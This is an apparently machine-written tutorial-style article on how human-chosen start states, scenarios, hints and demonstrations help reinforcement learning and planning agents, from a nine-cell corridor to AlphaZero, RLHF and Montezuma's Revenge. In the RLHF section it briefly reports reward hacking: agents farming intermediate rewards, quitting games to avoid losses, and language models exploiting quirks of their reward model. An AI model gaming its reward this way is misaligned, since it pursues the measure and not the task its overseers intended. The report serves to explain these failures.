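# Human-Chosen Starting Points, Scenarios and Examples in Reinforcement Learning and Planning

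## How an agent learns from simulated experience, and what a person can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting, collecting numerical rewards and shifting towards the actions that brought more of them. In planning, a related method, the program uses a model of its surroundings, such as the rules of chess, to try out courses of action before committing to one. Both need a great deal of practice, mostly in simulators, where the agent meets whatever situations the simulator or its own behaviour happens to produce. Such an agent can perform very well on average and still fail in a situation it has rarely met. People can correct this by choosing some of the practice themselves. They can start simulated runs from a position they know to be difficult, set up a particular race or traffic scene, point out a move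 the program has overlooked, or briefly take the controls.

### A robot in a corridor

In the beginners' tutorial *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control*, Sen, Panda and colleagues (2026) explain the basic vocabulary with a robot in a row of nine cells. The goal is cell 5, in the middle. The robot's *state* is the cell it stands in, and its *actions* are a step left and a step right. The step that reaches the goal brings a *reward* of +5, and every other step brings −1. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state until the robot reaches the goal or time runs out. The *value* of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy.

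The tutorial begins with a crude policy of always stepping right. From cell 1 the robot collects rewards of −1, −1, −1 and +5, so cell 1 has a value of 2. Cell 4, one step from the goal, has a value of 5. No policy does better from any of the first four cells. The policy fails beyond the goal, because a robot in cell 6 walks away from the goal to the end wall and stays there, losing a point with every step. Sen and colleagues correct this by hand so that the robot steps left in cells 6 to 9.

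If every training episode begins in cell 1, the robot can never reach cells 6 to 9, because the episode ends at cell 5. The faulty policy and the repaired one both score 2 every time, so running more episodes would not distinguish them. A person can expose the fault immediately by starting a few episodes in cell 8.

The starting point is in fact part of the formal definition of a task. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, define an episodic task by six things: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, the states that end an episode, and the *start-state distribution*, meaning the probability with which episodes begin in each state. If $d(s)$ is that probability and $v_\pi(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$, a natural measure of how good the policy is would be

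$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d(s)\, v_\pi(s).$$

If all the weight is on cell 1, the value of cell 8 is multiplied by zero, so the agent can be optimal by this measure even if it performs very badly in cell 8.

### Improvement by trial and error

The right policy is easy to see with nine cells, but in a large task nobody can list the consequences of every action, so the agent has to estimate them. In the simplest method, it runs many episodes under its current policy and estimates each visited state's value by averaging the total reward that followed. It then tries a different action in some state and follows the old policy afterwards. If the total reward exceeds the state's value, it adopts the new action there. In cell 6, for example, a step left earns 5 immediately, while the old policy leads to endless losses. The agent then repeats the process with the improved policy.

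Large systems store the policy in a neural network and adjust its weights slightly after each batch of experience, so what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. This helps the agent handle the small variations that occur in any task, but it helps much less when a situation looks ordinary and needs an unusual response.

Either way, as Sen and colleagues point out, a set of runs gives values only for the states those runs pass through, so in practice the agent needs episodes that begin all over the state space. *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* describes a long-standing solution called "exploring starts", in which each episode begins with a randomly chosen state and action and the agent follows its policy from there. This works well in a corridor, but in the game of Go, a random arrangement of stones is almost never a position that two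 competent players would reach, so most of the practice would be wasted.

### Planning by trying out futures

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) defines planning as any computation that takes a model of the environment and produces or improves a policy. The most important planning method for board games is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures from the current position. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, combines this search with a neural network. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes the procedure.

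Each round of the search starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network estimates the eventual result from that position and gives each legal move a prior probability, which is a first guess at how likely the move is to be worth playing. The search adds the position to the tree and uses the estimate to update the running average for each move on the path. After a fixed number of rounds, the program usually plays the move that the search has visited most.

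At each branch, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is its prior, $N(s)$ counts visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the move, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected, but it scales with the prior. Take $c=1$, and suppose the leading move has an average of 0.5 on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. A move with a prior of 1 in 100 and no visits scores $0.01\sqrt{N(s)}$. The search will run for more than 2,500 rounds before it looks at that move once. During training AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors at the current position, which gives neglected moves some chance. Still, if the network's first guess about a strong move is badly wrong, the program can play a great many games without discovering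 it.

### Self-play and the situations it misses

AlphaZero practices by *self-play*, which means playing against copies of itself. After the games, training adjusts the network so that its priors better match the share of the search's visits each move received, and its estimates better match the actual results. A better network improves the next search, which produces better games to train on. The process uses no human games. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes self-play methods as teaching themselves which examples to learn from.

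That selection has gaps. *Coverage* is the extent to which the training experience includes the situations in which the policy will have to act well, and self-play does not guarantee it. Trudeau and Bowling attribute part of the problem to where games begin. Every AlphaZero training game starts from the opening position, and the program deliberately randomizes its moves only for the first few turns, so it explores the later stages of the game less.

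The search itself keeps other positions out of the training games. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives the example of a slightly tricky chess position that the network evaluates as good for White when it is really good for Black. Standard search does not reach this position during self-play, so the network never gets the evidence that would correct its evaluation. *Search-contempt* changes the search so that it steers toward such positions.

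A third problem is that both players have the same weaknesses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares self-play results with an oracle that knows the correct outcome of each position, and counts the cases in which a player wins from a theoretically lost position. In these cases, the opponent is a copy of the same program and fails to punish a mistake that a more knowledgeable player would have punished. The win then enters the training data as evidence that the position was good. Early errors of this kind can distort all later self-play. The paper's central conclusion is that superhuman play can still be imperfect.

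An agent can get very little experience of a rare situation, even in a long training run. A situation that arises once in 10,000 episodes appears about 100 times in a million. If the current policy tries the right response in only one of every hundred such encounters, the agent sees it work about once in those million episodes. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that the main training run of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, lasted 19 days and generated 4.2 million games, which yielded about 241 million training samples. A situation that arose in one game in 10,000 would appear in 420 of those games. If each of them contributed one relevant position, those positions would make up fewer than two in every million samples.

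A program that loses every game containing the rare situation lowers its overall win rate by only one hundredth of a percentage point, so the weakness barely shows in the average result. Correcting it can take only a small share of training. Starting 5 per cent of a million episodes in the rare situation replaces 50,000 ordinary episodes and raises the number of encounters from about 100 to about 50,000.

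A program can make some of these choices itself. Researchers call the choice of starting states and actions for simulated experience "search control", a term from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook. Trudeau and Bowling's search control method, Go-Exploit, starts many new games from positions drawn at random from an archive of earlier games or searches. With the same amount of training, it learned more than AlphaZero in Connect Four and in Go on a small 9×9 board.

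Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, choose the positions more selectively. They restart most often from positions with high "regret", which is the average squared gap, over the rest of the game, between the program's estimates and the final result. Across 9×9 Go, Othello and Hex, their program finished on average 77 Elo points above AlphaZero, equivalent to winning about 61 per cent of the time, and 89 points above Go-Exploit. Restarting from archived positions at random therefore did not beat ordinary self-play in these tests, which suggests that the gain came from how the positions were chosen. The method also helped late in training. Starting from an already strong 9×9 Go network, it raised the win rate against KataGo from 69.3 to 78.2 per cent, while AlphaZero and Go-Exploit showed no improvement.

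Automatic methods like these draw their candidates from the program's own games and search trees, so a position that appears in neither cannot enter the archive. If both players misjudge a position in the same way, the game may end just as the program predicted, which leaves regret low. A person who has seen either kind of position elsewhere can still choose it for practice. The natural baseline for judging that person's contribution is a *generic policy*, one trained on ordinary or self-generated experience before anyone directs its practice to particular situations.

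### What a person can supply

Much of this depends on the *reset*, which puts a simulator into a chosen state so that an episode can begin there. *Physical AI* (2026) counts exact and inexpensive resets among the main things that simulation offers and physical systems lack. A researcher can replay the same starting state under different actions or disturbances and see what changes the outcome. The results describe only the simulator until someone has checked it against measurements of the real system.

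Most learning algorithms don't use this ability. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) observes that they typically follow the environment forward from wherever they are, as they would have to in the real world. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, ran a small test of the alternative in MountainCar, a standard exercise. For the first 2 million steps, they put the agent into a random state at the end of each 500-step episode. The agent ended with a better policy than the same algorithm trained without resets, and it kept the advantage after the resets stopped. The test used one simple environment and random states rather than well-chosen ones, so it shows only that varied starts can help.

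Vandergrift and colleagues also insist that resetting to an arbitrary state is possible only in a simulator. A person can carry a robot back to a certain spot, but carrying it is itself an event in the robot's environment, with its own delays and inaccuracies.

The table lists what a person can supply while leaving the reward as it is.

| Human input | What it looks like | Does it need a simulator that can be reset? |
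|---|---|---|
| Start state | The corridor robot begins in cell 8 | Yes |
| Scenario | A start state together with opponents, traffic or a time limit | Yes, and the person must be able to set those conditions too |
| Hint | A mark on one move that deserves more search | Yes, since the search returns to the same position again and again |
| Demonstration | A recording of a person performing the task | Not for imitation; yes for starting episodes partway through the recording |
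| Partial solution | The first steps or the outline of a proof | No separate simulator, since the system can resume from the written text at any time |
| Takeover, or intervention | A person steers a robot out of trouble and hands back control | No |

Hints address the weakness in the search formula directly. The notes to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describe positions in which the program always searches a potentially good but unexpected move more deeply. The person giving the hint does not have to prove that the move is good or say what follows it. If the move is bad, the search can reject it, and the main loss is some computing time.

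A demonstration provides much more information, but it also reflects the demonstrator's limits. Mu and Su note that an agent that only imitates cannot outperform the person it copies. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, overcame this limit by first imitating human games and then improving through reinforcement learning. A demonstration can also provide only starting states, so that the agent need not copy any of the recorded actions.

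Scenarios can also follow a planned order, called a *curriculum*. Narvekar and colleagues illustrate this with Quick Chess, a game for teaching children chess. The first stage uses a 5×5 board with only pawns, the next adds the king, and later stages add more pieces and larger boards until the child is playing full chess. Designing a curriculum takes knowledge of the task. When Narvekar and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020, people still built most curricula for reinforcement learning by hand, separately for each problem.

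## Choosing starting points compared with giving rewards

The training objective has two parts that a person can change. One is the distribution of starting states, and the other is the reward. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of starts that the agent will meet in use, and let $\mu$ be the distribution it practices from. Training maximizes the same weighted average of values as before, now taken over $\mu$:

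$$J_\mu(\pi) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, v_\pi(s).$$

Choosing starting points changes $\mu$, while reward-based human feedback changes the values $v_\pi$, because training turns people's scores or comparisons into a reward. In both cases, the agent still has to perform well from ordinary starts. Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022), in *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, use the term "$\mu$-reset model" for the first case, where the agent practices from $\mu$ but its goal remains a high value from $\rho$.

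### The best policy does not depend on where practice starts

When the policy is a table with a separate entry for every state, the agent can change its action in one state without affecting any other. At least one policy then has the highest possible value in every state at once. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) credits this theorem to Bellman and Dreyfus. The best action in a state depends only on what can happen from there, not on how the agent got there. If one policy is better in cell 2 of the corridor and another is better in cell 8, a third policy can follow the better of the two in each cell and do at least as well as both.

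The policy $\pi^*$ that is best in every state satisfies $v_\pi(s) \le v_{\pi^*}(s)$ for every policy $\pi$ and state $s$. Multiplying both sides by $\mu(s)$, which is never negative, and summing over states gives $J_\mu(\pi) \le J_\mu(\pi^*)$ for any choice of $\mu$. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) describes the solution as insensitive to the start distribution. In the corridor, the repaired policy earns 2 from cell 1 and 3 from cell 8, and no policy does better from either. It is therefore the best policy whether episodes all begin in cell 1, all begin in cell 8, or are split between the two in any proportion.

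The converse does not hold, since always stepping right is also optimal when every episode begins in cell 1. If $\mu$ gives some weight to every state, a policy must be optimal in all of them to reach the maximum. As long as the policy is a table, one that is optimal in every state therefore stays optimal when starts are added. Extra starts can only rule out policies that had reached the maximum without being optimal in every state.

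### Most changes to the reward change the best policy

Suppose a person sees the robot walk right from cell 1 to the goal, thinks of stepping right as progress, and adds a bonus of 2 points for it. A step right now earns +1 instead of −1. In cell 6 the robot can step left, collect 5 points and finish. It can also walk to the end wall and keep pushing against it, earning 1 point per step. By the sixth step this earns more than stepping left, and in a 100-step episode it earns 100 points. The faulty policy is now the best one, and longer training makes the agent more likely to find it.

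One kind of bonus avoids this problem. In *potential-based reward shaping*, the person assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that scales down future reward for every step of delay. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

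The corridor shows why, if we ignore discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and set the potential to minus the number of steps to the goal. A step towards the goal then adds one point, a step away subtracts one, and pushing against the wall changes nothing. The robot cannot gain points by walking back and forth, because the steps cancel out. Every route from cell 1 to the goal collects the same 4 extra points, which raises the value of cell 1 from 2 to 6. The course notes *Reward Shaping* derive the general rule that the value of each state changes by $-\Phi(s)$ under every policy, so the differences in value between actions stay the same.

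Ng and his co-authors also showed that potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when nothing more is known about the task. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for a standard family of algorithms, an agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but begins with $\Phi(s)$ added to its value estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are valuable. Like the choice of starting points, it does not change which policy is best, but it affects how quickly the agent learns, and a poor guess can slow learning badly.

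The choice of starting points matters even when it leaves the best policy unchanged, because real policies don't store a separate entry for each state, as a table would, and training doesn't reach every state.

### One policy for two situations

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so a change that improves its behaviour in one situation can make it worse in another. Suppose 99 per cent of ordinary starts are in situation A and 1 per cent are in situation B, and the policy receives the same input in both, so it has to take the same action. The table shows the reward for each action and the average reward under two mixes of starts.

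| Action | In A | In B | Average with 1% B | Average with 5% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| y | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9505 | 0.9525 |

Training on the natural frequencies selects x, which always fails in B. If B makes up a share $p$ of the starts, x earns $1-p$ and y earns $0.95 + 0.05p$, so y is better once $p$ exceeds $1/21$, or about 4.8 per cent. The person can therefore change the agent's behaviour by starting one episode in twenty in B. At the natural frequencies, y earns 0.9505 instead of the 0.99 that x earns.

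If the reward measures exactly what the person cares about, y is a worse policy, but it may be the better choice if a failure in B does much more harm than the one-point loss reflects. Multiplying the rewards in B by 4.95 without changing the starts would make the two actions equally good at the same point. So when a policy cannot treat the situations separately, choosing starts has the same effect as changing how much each situation counts.

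The conflict disappears if the policy can distinguish A from B, because it can then take x in A and y in B and earn 1 in both, under any mix. Extra practice in B can help the policy learn to do this if the difference is visible in its input and the network has not yet learned to use it. If the input lacks the distinguishing feature, practice cannot remove the conflict, and the person has to add the feature or accept the trade-off between A and B.

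Kakade and Langford (2002) warned in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that, within a restricted class of policies, the one that does best from $\mu$ may do poorly from the ordinary starts. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) recommend keeping the ordinary starts in the mix and using a network with enough capacity for the task. They think the large networks in common use often have enough. They also consider some bias acceptable when learning any reasonable policy is hard.

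### Starting where the best policy goes

The second reason that starting points matter is exploration, which applies even when the policy is stored as a table. *Policy-gradient methods*, a widely used family of training algorithms, raise the probability of actions that turned out better than the agent's average. They adjust the policy in each state in proportion to how often the current policy visits that state, so the agent's behaviour in a state it rarely visits hardly changes, however bad that behaviour is.

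Learning can even make this worse. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states, $i$ and $j$. At first the agent spends 80 per cent of its time in $i$ and 20 per cent in $j$. It learns to stay in $i$ more often, so it visits $j$ less and learns more slowly there. The share of time in $j$ falls as low as one part in ten million, and the average reward barely changes for a very long time. In larger tasks, the time an agent needs to find a distant reward by chance can grow exponentially with the distance.

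The *distribution mismatch coefficient* measures how badly the starts fit the task. Let $f^*(s)$ be the share of time that an optimal policy spends in state $s$ when it begins from ordinary starts, with later steps counting for less because of the discount. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all states, between this share and the share of training episodes that begin there:

$$D = \max_s \frac{f^*(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

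Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for a policy in table form,

$$J_\rho(\pi^*) - J_\rho(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{D}{1-\gamma}\; G_\mu(\pi).$$

The left side is how far the policy falls short of optimal from the ordinary starts. $G_\mu(\pi)$ is the largest improvement that any change of policy would bring from the training starts, as estimated from the current gradient. If training brings $G_\mu$ close to zero and $D$ is moderate, the policy must be nearly optimal from the ordinary starts too. If $D$ is huge, training can stall while the policy is still bad.

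The proof goes back to Kakade and Langford, who showed that the shortfall equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times an average, over the states that the *optimal* policy visits, of how much better its actions are than the current policy's. Training controls the average over the states visited during training instead. If the optimal policy spends 200 times as much of its time in some state as training does, an error there counts 200 times as much in the first average as in the second. The largest such factor therefore limits how much the two averages can differ. Because training spends at least a fraction $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ of its time in each state $s$, the final formula can use the starting distribution $\mu$ in place of the distribution of visits.

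Kakade and Langford used the ratio to bound the shortfall of an algorithm that mixes a little of an improved policy into its current one at each step. Agarwal and colleagues applied the idea to gradient methods and also bounded the number of updates these methods need. That bound grows with the square of $D$.

Suppose a game has three kinds of position, each treated as one state. A person adds starts in a rare type of ending until these make up 5 per cent of all starts. The other 95 per cent follow the ordinary distribution.

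| Position | Optimal policy's time | Ordinary starts | Ratio | Starts with 5% chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 85.5% | 0.58 |
| Middle game | 48% | 9.99% | 4.8 | 9.49% | 5.1 |
| Rare ending | 2% | 0.01% | 200 | 5.01% | 0.4 |

The coefficient falls from 200 to about 5, and the middle game now determines it. More starts in the rare ending would not change the bound. The guaranteed maximum number of updates falls by a factor of about 1,600 because it depends on $D^2$. This is a worst-case guarantee, and actual training time may change far less.

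The example also shows why training must keep the ordinary starts. If every episode began in the rare ending, the opening and the middle game would have a start probability of zero and the coefficient would be infinite. The agent could master the ending without learning how to open a game. If 5 per cent of episodes begin from chosen starts, the ratio for any other position rises by only about 5 per cent. Kakade and Langford suggest such a mixture so that training can still directly improve performance from the ordinary starts.

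Tavakoli and colleagues tested a mixture of ordinary and added starting points in four simulated control tasks, including making a humanoid figure move. Ten per cent of the agent's interactions followed from added starts, and all tests used ordinary starts. Performance improved in every task, and most where exploration was hardest. The added starts came from the agent's own memory, so the experiment supports using a mixture but does not test human choice of starting points.

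A person contributes knowledge of where to start. Spreading the starts evenly over all states keeps the coefficient below the number of states, as Xiao notes, but in a game like Go that number is far too large for the limit to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues point out that keeping $D$ small requires a start distribution built with some knowledge of the optimal policy. Kakade and Langford likewise suggest choosing $\mu$ from prior knowledge of the states that an optimal policy tends to visit. An experienced player can often supply this knowledge before training has found the optimal policy, because they can name positions that strong play passes through without knowing the best move in them.

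The coefficient $D$ can overstate how difficult a task is. AlphaZero begins every training game from the same position, which makes $D$ infinite, but it still learns because play carries it to later positions. A sharper version of the bound accounts for this by comparing the optimal policy's visits with those of the current policy. Difficulty also depends on the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues show that *natural policy gradient*, which cancels the effect of visit frequency on the size of the updates, does not depend on $D$ when it has exact gradients and stores the policy in a table. Exact gradients require knowing how good every action is in every state. When the agent has to estimate this from samples with a limited set of features, the coefficient reappears in their general bound. Other algorithms explore systematically and can solve, without human help, small tasks on which plain gradient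 methods fail.

### How human judgements become a reward

Everything so far has assumed that the reward is already right. The reward is easy to specify in a board game, because the rules determine who won. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a comfortable car ride, but human feedback can supply the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" for methods in which the feedback defines the agent's objective. It distinguishes these from assistance that only helps the agent achieve an objective it already has. By that definition, choosing starting points is assistance.

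In the simplest form of feedback, a person watches the agent and scores what it does, and the agent is trained on these scores. The designers still have to decide what a score means. A method called TAMER treats it as an estimate of how good the action is in the long run under ideal behaviour. COACH, a later method, treats it as a measure of how much better the action was than the agent's current behaviour, so the same action should get a lower score as the agent improves.

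Comparisons are now more common, partly because people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to produce a perfect one. First, the agent generates some behaviour, and the system shows a person two pieces of it. These may be two short clips of a simulated robot or two answers to the same question. The person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, researchers fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network, that assigns a number to each piece of behaviour. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers the first piece to the second with probability

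$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R_2 - R_1}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards of the two pieces. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. An advantage of 1 gives 73 per cent, and an advantage of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible.

Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual, with the learned number in place of a true reward. In many systems the two phases alternate, so that people also compare the behaviour of the improved agent. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as

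$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and $r$ is the learned reward. The last term is a penalty that grows as the model's answers diverge from those of a reference model, usually the model from before this stage of training, and $\tau$ sets its strength. The prompt serves as the start state, so here too a person can change either which prompts the model practices on or the reward for its answers.

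Comparisons only partly determine the reward. The Bradley–Terry formula depends on the difference between $R_1$ and $R_2$, so adding 10 to both leaves the predicted probability unchanged. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit the same human data equally well, even with unlimited data. This is harmless if those reward functions all have the same optimal policies.

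The ambiguity is more troublesome with finite data. Liu and colleagues give an example from the PRISM dataset, in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person preferred that answer. It was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious, and this one comparison cannot show which of those qualities made the person prefer it.

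### What the person needs to know, and what can go wrong

Choosing starting points and giving rewards require different knowledge. A person who gives rewards by comparing two attempts has to recognize the better outcome, but need not know how to produce it. Choosing a starting point requires recognizing a situation that the agent should practice. The person need not know what the agent should do there or be able to judge what it does, because the existing reward scores its behavior. This helps when the agent is stronger than the person. An amateur cannot reliably rank two moves by a superhuman Go program, but can still notice a kind of position in which it keeps losing.

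Starting points and rewards also convey different information. In the A and B example, the reward was already correct. A person who compared the actions honestly would prefer x in A and y in B, and an accurate reward model would reproduce the numbers in the table. An agent trained on natural frequencies would still choose x. More accurate judgements cannot fix this failure because it comes from the mix of situations, although exaggerating the reward in B could. Conversely, no choice of starting cell could teach the corridor robot that its owner would rather have it stop in cell 7.

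The same human input can be used to set rewards or to choose starting points. When a person takes over the controls, for example, a system can treat the takeover as evidence that the agent's behaviour was bad and lower the reward for it. It can also use the takeover only to put the agent in a new state from which to practise.

The methods also fail differently. An agent given a wrong reward will pursue it, and the better the agent is at learning, the more thoroughly it will do so. Kaufmann and colleagues describe agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Learned rewards have the same weakness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues that scored language models with both the reward model used in training and a separate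 reference model. The gap between the two scores shows how much a policy exploits quirks of its reward model. The survey concludes that too much optimization against a learned reward eventually harms performance on the true objective.

A bad choice of starts usually does less damage than a bad reward. If the chosen positions never arise in real use, the agent wastes some practice. If the policy also has limited capacity, it may do worse on ordinary starts in order to do better on the badly chosen ones, but this loss is bounded. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the starts is badly chosen, the rest are ordinary, and all values lie between 0 and 1. Compared with the best policy for the ordinary starts alone, the best policy for the mix loses at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ on those starts, because a larger loss would outweigh anything it could gain on the others. For a 5 per cent share, the bound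 is about 0.053. The A and B example reaches the bound at its tipping point, so the bound is tight. It assumes that training finds the best policy for the mix, which it may not. An error in the reward, by contrast, counts every time the agent collects that reward, as with the robot that earned a point for every push against the wall.

### Learned rewards also depend on coverage

A reward model learns from comparisons of particular behaviour and can be badly wrong about behaviour that nobody compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and on the behaviour of the optimized policy. For instance, if longer answers usually won the comparisons, the reward model may have learned to favour length. Optimization can then push the policy towards much longer answers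 than anyone judged, and at those lengths people may no longer prefer the longer answer.

The problem grows during training because the policy keeps changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers gives statistically inconsistent estimates for later policies, meaning that more data of the same kind would not correct them. It proposes periodically refitting the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This clearly improved results in summarization and chatbot tasks. However, reweighting cannot supply judgements about kinds of answers that are missing from the data.

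Some work on language models combines the two methods by pairing resets with a learned reward. A rare start takes the agent to situations where people have probably compared very little behavior, so the learned reward is least reliable where the agent gets the extra practice. Anyone combining the methods then has to collect comparisons from the new starts as well, or use a reward that can be checked independently, such as the result of a game.

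## Starting practice from moments in a human demonstration: Atari games and animated characters

In an Atari game the score is the reward, so nobody has to judge the agent's play. A few of these games are hard because the score rarely changes. The best known is *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player guides a figure through rooms with keys, doors and monsters. To earn its first points, the figure has to climb down two ladders, cross the room, jump over a skull and climb another ladder to a key. An agent that learns by trial and error gets no reward for completing only part of this sequence. A person recognizes a ladder and a key on sight, so researchers tried starting the agent's practice from points a person had already reached in the game.

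### A hundred saved moments

In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) saved 100 moments from a person's play, each as a copy of the console's memory. Whenever a training episode ended, the program loaded one of these checkpoints at random instead of restarting the game. The agent explored by occasionally pressing a random button, which was very unlikely to take it from the opening screen to the key but gave it a reasonable chance of reaching a reward a few steps from a checkpoint. Once the agent could collect that reward, it could learn to do so from further away.

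The agent trained for 50 million frames each on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, a detective game with similarly rare rewards. It averaged 379 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 177 for random play, and 1,264 points in *Private Eye*, compared with −41. It collected most of the rewards near its starting points. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it never learned to avoid monsters, since losing a life does not lower the score.

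The tests also began from human checkpoints, so these scores don't show how well the agent played from the start of the game. Random play probably got most of its 177 points because it started from these checkpoints too. Hosu and Rebedea say in one place that the test checkpoints differed from the training ones, but elsewhere they describe using one set for both.

They also tried giving the agent 5.5 hours of recorded human play as extra training data, with every episode starting at the beginning of the game. That agent scored only 218 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It trained for less than a third as long, so the comparison is rough, but 100 saved moments seem to have helped the agent more than hours of recorded moves.

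### Working backward through one recording

With random checkpoints, much of the practice starts too far from any reward to be useful. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, put the starts in order. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Load a state near the end of one recorded game and let the agent play on from there. Many copies of the agent do this in parallel, from slightly different moments.
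2. Count a run as a success if it scores at least as much as the demonstrator did over the rest of the recording.
3. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the game score.
4. When at least 20 per cent of runs succeed, move the starting point a little earlier.
5. Stop when the starting point reaches the beginning of the game.

The agent does not have to master a stretch of the game before moving to an earlier start, because every successful run from there takes it through that stretch again.

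The agent's network uses a memory of recent frames, which would be empty when the agent starts in the middle of a game. The program therefore fills the memory by replaying the part of the recording just before the starting point, and leaves those steps out of the training data.

Salimans and Chen explain the benefit with a toy problem, the *blind cliff walk*. The agent starts at one end of a row of states and has two actions. One moves it a step forward, and the other sends it over the cliff and back to the start. Which action does which can differ from state to state. The only reward is at the far end.

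Suppose the walk takes $N = 20$ correct choices. An untrained agent that starts at the beginning gets them all right with probability $1/2^{20}$, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average to get its first reward, and it has nothing to learn from until then.

If the agent instead starts one step from the end, it finds the reward within a try or two. Each time the start moves back a step, the agent has one new choice to guess and already knows the rest. Each of the 20 stages takes on the order of 20 steps, so the total is on the order of $20^2 = 400$. A real learning algorithm needs more repetitions, but in Salimans and Chen's tests, training time grew with the square of $N$ when the algorithm worked backward and exponentially when it always started at the beginning. Starting from states in the recording keeps the mismatch coefficient in the bound discussed earlier small, because the best policy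 also visits those states.

The method also worked on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a much messier game. Salimans and Chen, who describe themselves as novices at the game, recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The demonstration lasted about 15 minutes and scored 71,500 points. The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes, while the best earlier result in their comparison was 41,098. The agent collected diamonds they had left behind and used a key that reappears after a while, which they had not known about.

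The method required little human effort but a lot of computing. Training ran on 128 graphics processors for two weeks and used about 50 billion frames, equivalent to about 26 years of play at the console's normal speed. Salimans and Chen had the resources for only one such run, so they could not say how reliably the method works.

The result was also fragile. The game is deterministic, so the usual test of whether an agent has learned more than a fixed route is to repeat its previous action with a probability of 25 per cent at each frame. Under this test, the agent's average score fell by almost seven-eighths, to about 10,000. That was still better than any published result the researchers knew of under such disturbances. A random delay at the start of the game did little harm.

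The method did poorly on two other Atari games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*. When an agent starts from an earlier point in the recording, it almost never reaches exactly the later states it has already practised from, so it has to treat nearly identical states alike. Salimans and Chen suspected that this was harder in these games because their screens are harder to read. They also never found training settings that let them move the starting point all the way back to the beginning. Later work overcame both problems with a modified version of the same algorithm.

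### Starting in mid-air

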